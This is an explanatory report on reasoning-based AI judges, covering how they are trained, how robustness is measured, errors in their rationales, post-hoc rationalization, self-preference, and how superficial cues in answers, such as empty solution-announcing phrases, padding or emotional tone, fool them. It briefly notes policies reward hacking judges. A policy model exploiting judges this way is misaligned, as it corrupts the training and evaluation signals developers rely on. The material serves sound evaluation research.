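# Reasoning-Based AI Judges: Errors in Their Own Reasoning and Manipulation Through the Text They Read

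## How a reasoning judge works and what robustness means

A reasoning judge is a language model that grades other language models' answers and writes out its reasoning before giving each grade. In evaluation, developers use a judge to compare the answers of rival models, and its grades determine which model ranks higher. In training, a judge grades the answers of the model being trained (the policy), and a learning algorithm makes the better-graded kinds of answer more likely. A short program can grade answers that are simply right or wrong, like the result of a sum. Developers use judges for essays and advice because no such program can grade them, and human graders are slow and expensive.

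The outcome then depends on the grades. A judge may grade wrongly because it reasons badly. Its grade may also shift because of something in the text that is unrelated to quality, such as an angry tone.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judges and how judges are used in security, defines a judge as a function that takes the answers to evaluate and a context containing the instructions and grading criteria. It returns a score, label, ranking or preference, with or without reasons.

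*Grading against a reference answer.* The judge sees the question, an answer already known to be correct, and the answer to grade. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

J(question, reference answer, answer) → YES or NO.

The policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge answers YES and 0 if the judge answers NO. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes the training of a very large model, uses a looser rule in which the policy gets 1 if the judge finds its answer at least as good as the reference.

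In single-answer scoring, the judge sees a question and one answer and returns a number, often from 0 to 9 or 0 to 10. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Justice or Prejudice?* that without a reference, such scores are hard to make objective and context easily sways them.

A judge that compares two answers returns the better one. The judges in *Think-RM* (2025) can also express how much better it is, on a scale from −3 to 3 that leaves out zero. The verdict may change when the two answers swap places. Comparison also takes more computation in training, because eight answers to one question make 28 possible pairs.

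### Scalar models, immediate verdicts and written reasoning

A scalar reward model is a language model with its text output removed and a single number, r, put in its place. Its usual training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of 2 points thus means an 88% chance that a human would prefer A. Training adjusts r, which gives a score without reasons, until the formula fits a record of human preferences.

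A judge that answers at once keeps its text output but writes only the verdict. In the version that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Verifiers*, the prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes":

score = p(Yes | question, answer).

A reasoning judge first generates a rationale, z, and the verdict then depends on the rationale as well:

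score = p(Yes | question, answer, z), with z drawn from the model's own output.

A judge can write a different rationale each time it runs, so it can score the same answer differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores from 32 rationales to reduce the effect of an error in any one of them.

A judge of either of these text-writing kinds is a generative reward model when its grade serves as a training reward. The name does not imply reasoning. For example, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) covers generative reward models that grade against a reference answer and were trained to do so without step-by-step rationales.

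### Why written reasoning looked like protection

The early case for reasoning drew on examples like one from Zhang and colleagues in 2024. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 *each* with 20% off for the pair. How much does he save? The solution being judged treated $10 as the full price of the pair, so it put the discounted price at $8 instead of $16 and the savings at $42 instead of $34. A scalar model gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning judge recomputed the price of the pair, found the error and gave the solution 0.0015. The gain extended beyond this example. When judges in the same experiments had to pick the best of several solutions to grade-school problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

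*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared all three kinds of judge on preferences. Just asking a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reason before choosing raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known preferences, from 60.6% to 75.2%. Among trained judges, reasoning helped mostly on unfamiliar material. On mathematics, code and logic items like those in the training data, the scalar models scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning items, which none of the judges had trained on, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the judge that answered at once scored 70.8%, and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance.

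This led to the hope that reasoning would make judges harder to fool. A scalar model can learn only that long, tidy answers tend to win, while a judge that has to work through the content has a chance to notice when a tidy answer is wrong. *RMB* (2024), another test collection for reward models, speculated similarly that because people weigh pros and cons before they state a preference, a model that does the same should judge better. The argument for robustness is plausible, but in 2024 it was an extrapolation from accuracy. Mahan and colleagues listed robustness against adversaries, and against policies that exploit the judge, as future work.

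In May 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of giving it text to copy, to train judges to reason at length. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *J1* that their judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck correctness, all of which are desirable habits in a judge meant to be hard to fool.

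### How developers train a reasoning judge

Reasoning judges are usually trained in two steps, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *RM-R1*. The first is imitation, or distillation. A stronger model receives a question, two answers and a label marking the better one, and writes a rationale in favour of the labelled answer. The model being trained as a judge then learns to reproduce the rationale followed by the label, word by word. *RM-R1* used about 8,700 such examples.

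The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own rationale and verdict, and receives a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. This reward does not depend on the rationale, so the training is outcome-only. A penalty keeps the judge from moving too far from its starting point.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on labelled pairs of answers that they constructed, rather than by imitation. For mathematics, they paired right answers with wrong ones. For open-ended requests, they had a model answer a garbled version of the request so that its answer would be worse than one to the original. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, and an additional reward only if it chose correctly with the answers presented in both orders.

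How much each training step contributes depends on the set-up. In the 2025 ablation by Chen and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench untrained, 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 91.4% after the full recipe, which adds imitation and better prompts. Most of that last gain came from the prompts, since the model reached 90.8% with them but without imitation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a much larger role for reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two stories a reference judge preferred, and it scored 60.0% untrained, 64.7% after imitation and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning after imitation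 mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

A likely explanation is that the two judges imitated different kinds of models. Liu and colleagues trained their judge to imitate the model that had supplied the labels, so imitation already taught it what the labels reward. The story judge imitated an ordinary model with no special knowledge of the preferences the judge had to predict. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning judges agreed with the labeling model only slightly more than judges that answered immediately, once both had been trained on the same labels.

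### One comparison from prompt to reward

Mahan and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. An untrained judge compared the answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other criteria, repeatedly found B more detailed, and chose B. The trained judge also began by faulting A for a lack of depth, but then noted that the user had asked for two species and that B named three. It chose A, the better answer.

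Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, the verdict for A would earn +1 and the verdict for B −1, though Mahan and colleagues trained their judge by another method. The common algorithm for this step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several judgments of the same item and compares them. Suppose three of four judgments choose A and one chooses B. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Each judgment for A then gets a weight of (1 − 0.5) / 0.87 = 0.58, and the judgment for B gets −1.73. The algorithm makes every word of the judgments for A more likely, including the rationale, and every word of the judgment for B less likely.

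Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out a bonus. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts on items that their judge mostly got right in both orders. Doubling every correct reward in a group also doubles the standard deviation, so the bonus gave the judge no training signal about order.

Now suppose one of the three judgments for A had resulted from A coming first. That judgment would still have counted 0.58, like the other two.

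### Two separate questions

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this gap. It treats a judgment as a rationale and a verdict. The expected outcome reward depends only on the probability of a correct verdict, so two judges that are right equally often receive the same expected reward, whatever their rationales say.

One subject of this report is errors in the judge's own reasoning, which can occur without any tampering. The rationale may contain a false claim, omit the flaw that matters, or support one answer while the verdict names the other. In a showcase example from Chen and colleagues, the 2025 judge compares two answers that list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It correctly prefers the more careful one, partly because the other lists vision loss, which the rationale calls untypical. That reason may be an error, since retinal damage is a known complication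 of the disease. Researchers measure such cases by spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason, and by rationale consistency, the share of human experts' reasons that the rationale recovers.

The other subject is manipulation through the text the judge reads. The fault starts in the input, which may contain a superficial cue, an empty answer worded like the start of a solution, or an instruction addressed to the judge. Someone may have planted it, or a policy in training may have happened upon something the judge scores too highly, which is reward hacking. The two subjects overlap when a cue affects the verdict through the rationale, but they need different tests. Studying faulty reasoning requires reading the rationale, while an examiner can detect manipulation from the verdicts alone by changing the input and counting how often the verdict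 changes.

### Three measures of robustness

A judge that picks the better of two answers in 95 of 100 ordinary cases is good by the usual standard.

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong or empty answers that a judge accepts. If the same model also grades single answers against a reference and accepts 20 out of 50 answers with no content, its false positive rate is 20/50, or 40%. The 95% figure did not reflect this weakness because none of the ordinary cases contained an empty answer.

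Ye and colleagues introduced the *robustness rate*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change that should not matter. If one answer in each of the 100 pairs is rewritten in an angry tone with its content intact, and 70 verdicts stay the same, the robustness rate is 70%. Many judges are slightly random, so some verdicts would have changed anyway. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also sent the unchanged prompt twice and recorded how often the verdict repeated. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtract the robustness rate from this repeat rate. If the judge in the example repeats 98 of 100 verdicts, the rewriting accounts for 98 − 70 = 28 percentage points.

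The *attack success rate* is the share of initially correct verdicts that a manipulation turns wrong. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) explains that initially wrong verdicts are excluded because an attack cannot break a decision that was already wrong. Suppose that, of the 30 verdicts that changed, 27 went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. The attack success rate is then 27/95, or 28%, and accuracy falls from 95% to 71%.

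None of the three metrics means much unless accuracy is reported with it. A judge that rejects every answer has a false positive rate of zero, and one that always picks the answer on the left has a perfect robustness rate against changes in tone.

Real judges show the same gap between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In 2025, GPT-4o was so widely trusted that researchers measured other judges by their agreement with it. That same year, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted 28.9% of answers to one set of general questions when the answers contained only a phrase announcing a solution. In 2024 tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude 3.5 repeated 99.9% of its verdicts on factual items when nothing changed, but only 66.0% when the emotional tone changed.

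Lukassen and colleagues ran these tests again in October 2026, on judges that wrote a short explanation before the verdict. On unaltered factual items, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better answer 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%. With padding or an emotional tone added, the figures fell to 77% and 84%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, at least 17 of every 94 correct verdicts therefore turned wrong, an attack success rate of at least 18%. The same calculation gives at least 13% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Chance explains little of the fall, because both judges repeated about 99% of their verdicts on these items. The rewriting may explain some of it. Both answers in each pair were correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite can make the clearer answer less clear. A changed verdict would then not be a mistake. Lukassen and colleagues had no human graders check the rewrites, so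 we don't know how much of the fall is due to tone.

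## How an error in the judge's reasoning reaches the verdict

A reasoning judge can write a different rationale each time it runs, so its accuracy depends on how often it writes each kind of rationale and how often each kind leads to the right verdict.

### The verdict as a sum over rationales

Let x stand for everything the judge reads, r for a rationale and v for a verdict. Then

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(v | r, x), summed over every rationale r that the judge could write.

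P(r | x) is the probability that the judge writes rationale r after reading x, and P(v | r, x) is the probability that it then gives verdict v. The verdict depends on x as well as r because the judge can still read the answer when it writes the verdict, and could in principle give a verdict that isn't based on r.

Suppose the judge grades a solution that contains one mistake. On 70% of runs it finds the mistake while reasoning, and it then rules "incorrect" 98% of the time. On the other 30% it misses the mistake but still rules "incorrect" 5% of the time. The judge is then right with probability 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.701. It is wrong on the remaining 29.9% of runs, made up of 28.5% where it missed the mistake and only 1.4% where it found it. On another 1.5% of runs, the verdict is correct but the rationale doesn't justify it.

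In practice the verdict may follow the rationale even more closely than this. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied fact-checking judges, which rule on whether a set of evidence supports a claim. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, which wrote its reasoning before its ruling. In all 279 rulings, the model gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.99998, because it had already stated the ruling in its reasoning and the verdict only repeated it. For such a judge, P(v | x) is the share of rationales that end in v, and the probability of the verdict on a single run doesn't reveal any doubt.

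### Four kinds of reasoning error

A judge may solve the problem itself, get it wrong, and then mark a correct answer wrong because it differs from the judge's own. This ties a model's skill at judging a task to its skill at doing it. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the two skills in eleven models from 2024, which gave their verdicts without reasoning. The share of problems a model solved correlated with the share of answer pairs it judged correctly at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming.

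A judge's accuracy should depend less on its ability to solve the problem when checking an answer is easier than finding one. A judge can check a finished Sudoku row by row without being able to solve one, but checking a compound's boiling point takes the same knowledge as stating it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that having one model check another's solutions helped more on Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than on science and general knowledge.

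The judge may also misread the answer or describe something that is not in it. To test for this, Sun and colleagues edited one of two answers slightly, changing a point that mattered to the comparison, and checked whether the judge's rationale changed too. In 34.0% of cases, a judge built on the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B repeated a claim that the edit had made false. A judge built on the 2025 model Qwen3-8B did so in 30.5%. In these cases, the judge seems to have described the kind of answer it expected rather than the one it received.

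A rationale can contain only true statements and still miss the flaw that should decide the verdict. A judge that compares two programs may praise one for its comments and clear variable names and never notice that it crashes on an empty list. Judges often approve an answer in vague terms instead of checking it. Before the extra training that Sun and colleagues propose, 35.0% of the reasons in their small judge's rationales called an answer correct without giving concrete evidence.

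Finally, the verdict may contradict the judge's own reasons. Xu's judges could rule that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges ruled the claim refuted rather than the evidence conflicting, with an average confidence of 0.96, although the prompt told them not to pick a side in such cases.

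In another of Xu's tests, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim, then ruled with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side on 27 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and on 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, this happened on 23 of 33 such claims. In these cases, the judges typically listed two pieces of opposing evidence. Some of the rulings may be defensible, because a judge can list weak evidence and rightly give it little weight. Xu planned an independent human check of the dataset's labels but did not complete it.

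In the formula, wrong solutions, misreadings and missed flaws all raise P(r | x) for faulty rationales. If the verdict nearly always copies the end of the rationale, as it did for gpt-oss-120b, contradictions usually belong to P(r | x) too, rather than to P(v | r, x), because they arise within the rationale, between the evidence and the concluding sentence.

### Ten checks in a row

Even a small error rate adds up over a long rationale. Suppose a judge grades a household budget with ten lines of arithmetic and checks each line correctly with probability 0.95. The probability that all ten checks are right is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. A reasoning judge can also go back and correct its errors. If it corrects 60% of them, errors remain on only 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of lines, and the probability that none remain in the rationale rises to 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

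This calculation assumes that slips are independent of one another and that every uncorrected slip makes the verdict wrong. Neither is generally true.

Slips can share a cause. For example, a judge that misreads the column headings may get every line wrong. If each of the ten checks is 95% accurate, the share of rationales with no slips can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all ten checks always fail together, and 50% if no rationale contains more than one slip.

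Whether a model corrects an error also depends on the kind of error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, inserted wrong numbers into models' reasoning on math word problems and had the models continue. GPT-4 recovered most often from a miscopied number, whose correct value was still in the earlier text. It recovered less often from a miscalculation, and least often when the same wrong result appeared twice. A judge may therefore be least likely to correct errors it has already used in later steps, and an average correction rate would not show this.

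An uncorrected error is less likely to make the verdict wrong when the judge has fewer verdicts to choose from. With only two, a judge whose reasoning has failed will still be right about half the time by luck. If 60% of rationales are sound and the judge is effectively guessing in the rest, 80% of verdicts are right (60% plus half of the remaining 40%), and a quarter of those right verdicts come with faulty reasoning.

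*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a correct conclusion is a less reliable sign of valid reasoning when models compare answers than when they solve mathematics problems. In mathematics, the models' answers were almost always right when their reasoning was valid and wrong when it was not, since flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right number. When models compared two answers, they often chose the right one but gave a critique that did not match the one a human wrote.

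The chance of a wrong verdict also depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the judge accepts the budget only if it finds no fault in any line. It then accepts a correct budget with probability 0.60, since a single false alarm leads to rejection. It accepts a budget with one wrong line only if it misses that line and raises no false alarm on the other nine, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 0.03. A judge whose errors were independent would thus reject many correct answers and accept very few wrong ones. A real judge that accepts many plausible wrong solutions is probably skipping checks or making correlated errors, such as those caused by a misconception that makes every step look right.

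### Whether the rationale drives the verdict

In the account so far, the verdict follows from the rationale. A judge could instead choose a verdict as soon as it reads the answers and then write a rationale to fit. In both cases, the formula holds and the verdict is nearly certain once the rationale is complete.

If the judge bases its verdict on the rationale, errors in the rationale can carry over to the verdict, but someone who reads the rationale has a chance of catching them. If the judge writes the rationale to fit a verdict it has already reached, such errors do less harm, but reading the rationale is no check on the judge. For example, the judge could base its verdict on an answer's length but write a sensible discussion of the answer's accuracy. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to intervene. They can change the rationale, keep the rest of the input the same and see whether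 the verdict changes. They can also change something irrelevant in the input and compare the effects on the verdict and the rationale.

Some evidence that models commit to an answer early comes from their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied problem solvers, not judges. A simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different answer, the model often gave that answer, and sometimes justified it with invented premises or with arguments that did not lead to it.

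The evidence on judges is less direct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that in four judges, the activations just before the verdict predict whether the verdict will change when the two answers swap places. The study does not show that those activations cause the change. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened in 41 judges and found that edits a little over halfway through the network were typically enough to change the verdict. But they took the verdicts directly from the judges' output probabilities, so their experiment cannot show what a written rationale contributes.

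Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that a judge can have the relevant information and still give a wrong verdict. They used a test set in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. This shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the judges used it to reach their verdicts.

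Xu found something similar without looking inside the models. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side on 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of its 44 claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of its 45, and both quoted a passage for each side. When the judges had correctly chosen a side, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. However, a direct question may draw attention to a conflict that played no part in the original ruling.

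### Changing the labels on the answers

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) labeled summaries to test whether judges' explanations are rationalizations. Five small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compared two summaries of the same document. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarization software. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was really better.

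The judges received the summaries without labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, or with an official-looking badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, a judge gave its verdict under the swapped labels and then received the original ones. If labels had no effect on a judge, the probability of its verdict would be the same with or without them, P(v | x, label) = P(v | x), and its explanations would not systematically change either.

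Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The simplest asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, which they call proof-before-preference, had the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. The judge could not then change the notes and had to derive its scores and verdict from them alone.

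With the simple prompt and the criteria prompt, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts after learning the original labels. With frozen notes, they changed only 5–22%. Even when a judge gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with no labels, its explanations differed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

The last result may be weaker evidence of rationalization than it looks, even though the explanation changes and the verdict does not. The change is scored as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two explanations, a standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning. A score of 0.75 requires c = −0.5, which would make the explanations close to opposites, and that is very unusual for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold,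 a measure Tapwal and colleagues also define. The explanations also did not mostly move towards the labels. Even for Mistral-7B, whose explanations followed the labels most, the alignment score was about 0.43 out of 1.

The effect on verdicts is also hard to interpret. With the simple prompt, the judges' verdicts shifted entirely in the direction of the original labels, but hardly at all towards the swapped ones. That could happen if any label, whatever its content, pushed a judge towards the same summary. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know how large or stable these shifts are.

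A more basic problem is that the output format for both the simple prompt and the criteria prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. These models write from left to right, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. Only the frozen-notes procedure clearly resembles a reasoning judge, and its verdicts mostly stayed the same. Part of that stability may come from ties, since without labels, judges with frozen notes called 82–94% of the pairs equal, while judges with the simple prompt almost never did.

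The study's formal definition of a faithful explanation does not suit reasoning judges either. It requires that the explanation not help predict the verdict once the evidence is known, or P(v | r, x) = P(v | x) in the notation above. A judge that uses its rationale to reach a verdict will break this condition whenever different rationales for the same evidence lead it to different verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues do not test the condition directly, and their experiments are best read as a test of whether labels matter. When small judges explain a verdict after giving it, the explanation is evidently a poor guide to what produced the verdict.

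### Altering the reasoning midway

A more direct test is to change the reasoning itself. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) did this with nine open-weight reasoning models from 2025, though the models were solving problems rather than judging answers. The researchers chose 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They stopped each model's reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, altered it, and had the same model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

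They made seven kinds of change. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or an unrelated encyclopedia passage. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of reasoning on another subject.

The models usually recovered, and many did so almost every time. When the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between them, the two strongest models still reached the right answer more than 99% of the time. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

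How well a model recovered depended more on its own ability than on the quality of the reasoning it continued. In one experiment, a different model took over after an alteration 30% of the way through the reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was robust on 67.1% of problems when it continued the reasoning of QwQ-32B, which is about twenty times as large. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% when it continued the smaller model's reasoning.

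Much of the recovery was visible in the text. After a disturbance, the models often wrote "Wait" and questioned the step they had just read. Such doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, which kept the content but removed much of the hedging, lowered the share of doubtful sentences afterwards to 7.6%. It also caused the most consistent drop in correct answers, although the paraphrase contained no mistake.

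The drop in accuracy after a change of style is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer, because accuracy should not have fallen if the models had already settled on their answers. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration also helped, though usually by a few percentage points on the logic problems. The largest gain was 20.5 points, after an early switch to an unrelated subject.

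Recovering from an error takes extra computation. A wrong step made the reasoning 9–32% longer in eight of the nine models and nearly five times as long in the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The recovery rates are far above the 60% in the ten-check example, but they probably overstate how often a judge would recover. The researchers used only problems that every model could already solve, whereas a judge must often grade an answer it could not have produced. A judge that writes a short rationale also has less room to notice and correct a mistake. A wrong step written by another model may be easier to spot than one that comes from the judge's own misconception.

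A model can reach the correct answer after an alteration by pointing out the error or by silently carrying on with the right number. Yee and colleagues sorted the continuations by hand to tell these apart. All three models in this 2024 study recovered more often from large errors, which added 101 to a number, than from small ones, which added 1. GPT-4 did so by pointing out the error more often, but for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B the extra recoveries were mostly or entirely silent. In a silent recovery, the answer does not follow from the text as written, so a judge that behaved this way would give a correct verdict after a rationale that still contained the error.

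*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) comes closer to testing a judge. It used LLaDA-8B, a language model from 2025, to check claims against evidence and rule them true or false. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, so it can fill in the words of its output in any order instead of from left to right. Devasier could therefore fix either the verdict or the justification and have the model complete the other.

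With a wrong verdict in place, LLaDA wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict 44% of the time. In the other 56%, it rationalized the verdict, mostly with bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. In one case, it was judging the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence contained no dates, but LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on September 26.

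Devasier then hid words such as "true" and "false" in these corrupted justifications, fed them back to the model, and asked for the verdict alone. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 86.2% in normal use and 97.1% with justifications written by humans. The human writers already knew the verdict they were explaining, so their justifications may make the task too easy. Still, the gap shows that this model relies heavily on the justification it is given, even when all the evidence is available.

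More reasoning could make LLaDA less accurate. It normally settled on a verdict within the first few steps of generation. When Devasier held the verdict back until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model often had the right verdict early, then changed it as errors entered the justification.

These results may not carry over to ordinary judges. The justifications were only about 48 tokens long, and the experiment tested only one model, which was of an unusual type. In Devasier's comparison with two models that write from left to right, the order of justification and verdict made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 72.5% with the justification first and 69.7% with the verdict first, while Qwen3-8B (2025) scored 88.0% and 89.5%.

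Von Recum and colleagues altered problem solvers' reasoning midway and had them continue. No published experiment seems to have done this to an ordinary reasoning judge and counted how many of its verdicts on other models' answers change. Xu tried a milder intervention, requiring judges to list the evidence first. This reduced one-sided rulings on conflicting claims from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the reduction came from judges that now also called one-sided evidence conflicting.

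The rationale's influence on the verdict may vary even within one judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges that read arguments about a proposed answer. The gpt-oss judge, a 2025 model, worked through the problem on its own when it read arguments from only one side. When it could read opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it tended to rely on them instead, even when its verdict was correct. In those cases, its rationale mostly restated what others had said.

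The most plausible reading of these tests is that a rationale influences the verdict but does not fully determine it. If so, some errors in the rationale will affect the verdict, and the verdict will sometimes have causes that the rationale does not mention.

### Wrong solutions that resemble the judge's own

In the ten-check example, the judge almost never accepted a wrong answer. In real tests, judges accept wrong answers more easily when those answers resemble what they would have written themselves. Lu and colleagues studied this in 2025 with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each model solved the problems and also judged solutions, writing out its reasoning before ruling a solution correct or incorrect.

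Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, such as Qwen3, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. For twelve of the models, Lu and colleagues also measured how similar each pair's solutions were in meaning. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong solutions when the solver's output was more like their own, both within families and across them. This is a correlation, and the measure compares whole solutions, so it does not show that the judge and the solver made the same mistake.

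The cost shows up when a developer uses the judge as a filter and keeps sampling solutions until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues define the judge's gain as

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

Suppose 60% of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of these. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82% of the solutions it accepts are correct, a gain of 22 points over the original 60%. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the share is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28) = 66%, a gain of only 6 points. In the experiments, gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families.

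Training models to reason widened this difference. The trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 accepted more of their own wrong solutions than the untrained versions did, but became more useful for judging solutions from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work as they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's. Any remaining errors would then be ones the model cannot detect. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 also became more lenient towards its own solutions, even though only 1–2% of them contained such phrases.

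Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the worst case, in which a judge must choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B, a strong model from 2024, chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones in such cases, although they gave fewer wrong answers overall. The prompt did not say which model had written which answer, so the judge may simply have repeated its original mistake when comparing them.

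The judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and models trained to reason at length chose theirs least often. The relative improvement was larger in mathematics and programming than on factual questions. This makes sense if reasoning helps a judge find a miscalculation but cannot supply a fact the judge does not know.

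## Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

A judge can choose the better answer without identifying why it is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example in which two answers list causes of the French Revolution. The judge chose the better one, but its rationale praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. A human expert had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

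The researchers measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compare pairs of answers and write down their reasons. When three models from 2025 reached the correct verdict, their rationales failed to match the expert's main arguments in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales.

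### Equal rewards for unequal reasons

In the earlier group of four judgments, three choose the better answer, A, and one chooses B. If two of the three identify the real flaw in B and the third prefers A for its bullet points, all three still get the same weight, so outcome-only training also makes the bullet-point rationale more likely. If all four judgments choose A, their rewards are equal and every weight is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the group, however much the rationales differ.

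Some training data contain a written explanation of why the better answer won. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the outcome reward does not use this explanation.

Outcome rewards can still favour sound reasoning if it reaches the right answer much more often than the alternatives do. This is usually true in mathematics, except on multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds too often. Developers often drop these questions from training or reword them to require a free-form answer. A comparison of two answers cannot be reworded this way. If careful checking picks the right answer 85% of the time and choosing the more detailed answer works 80% of the time, the outcome reward favours careful checking only slightly.

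### Matching the experts' reasons

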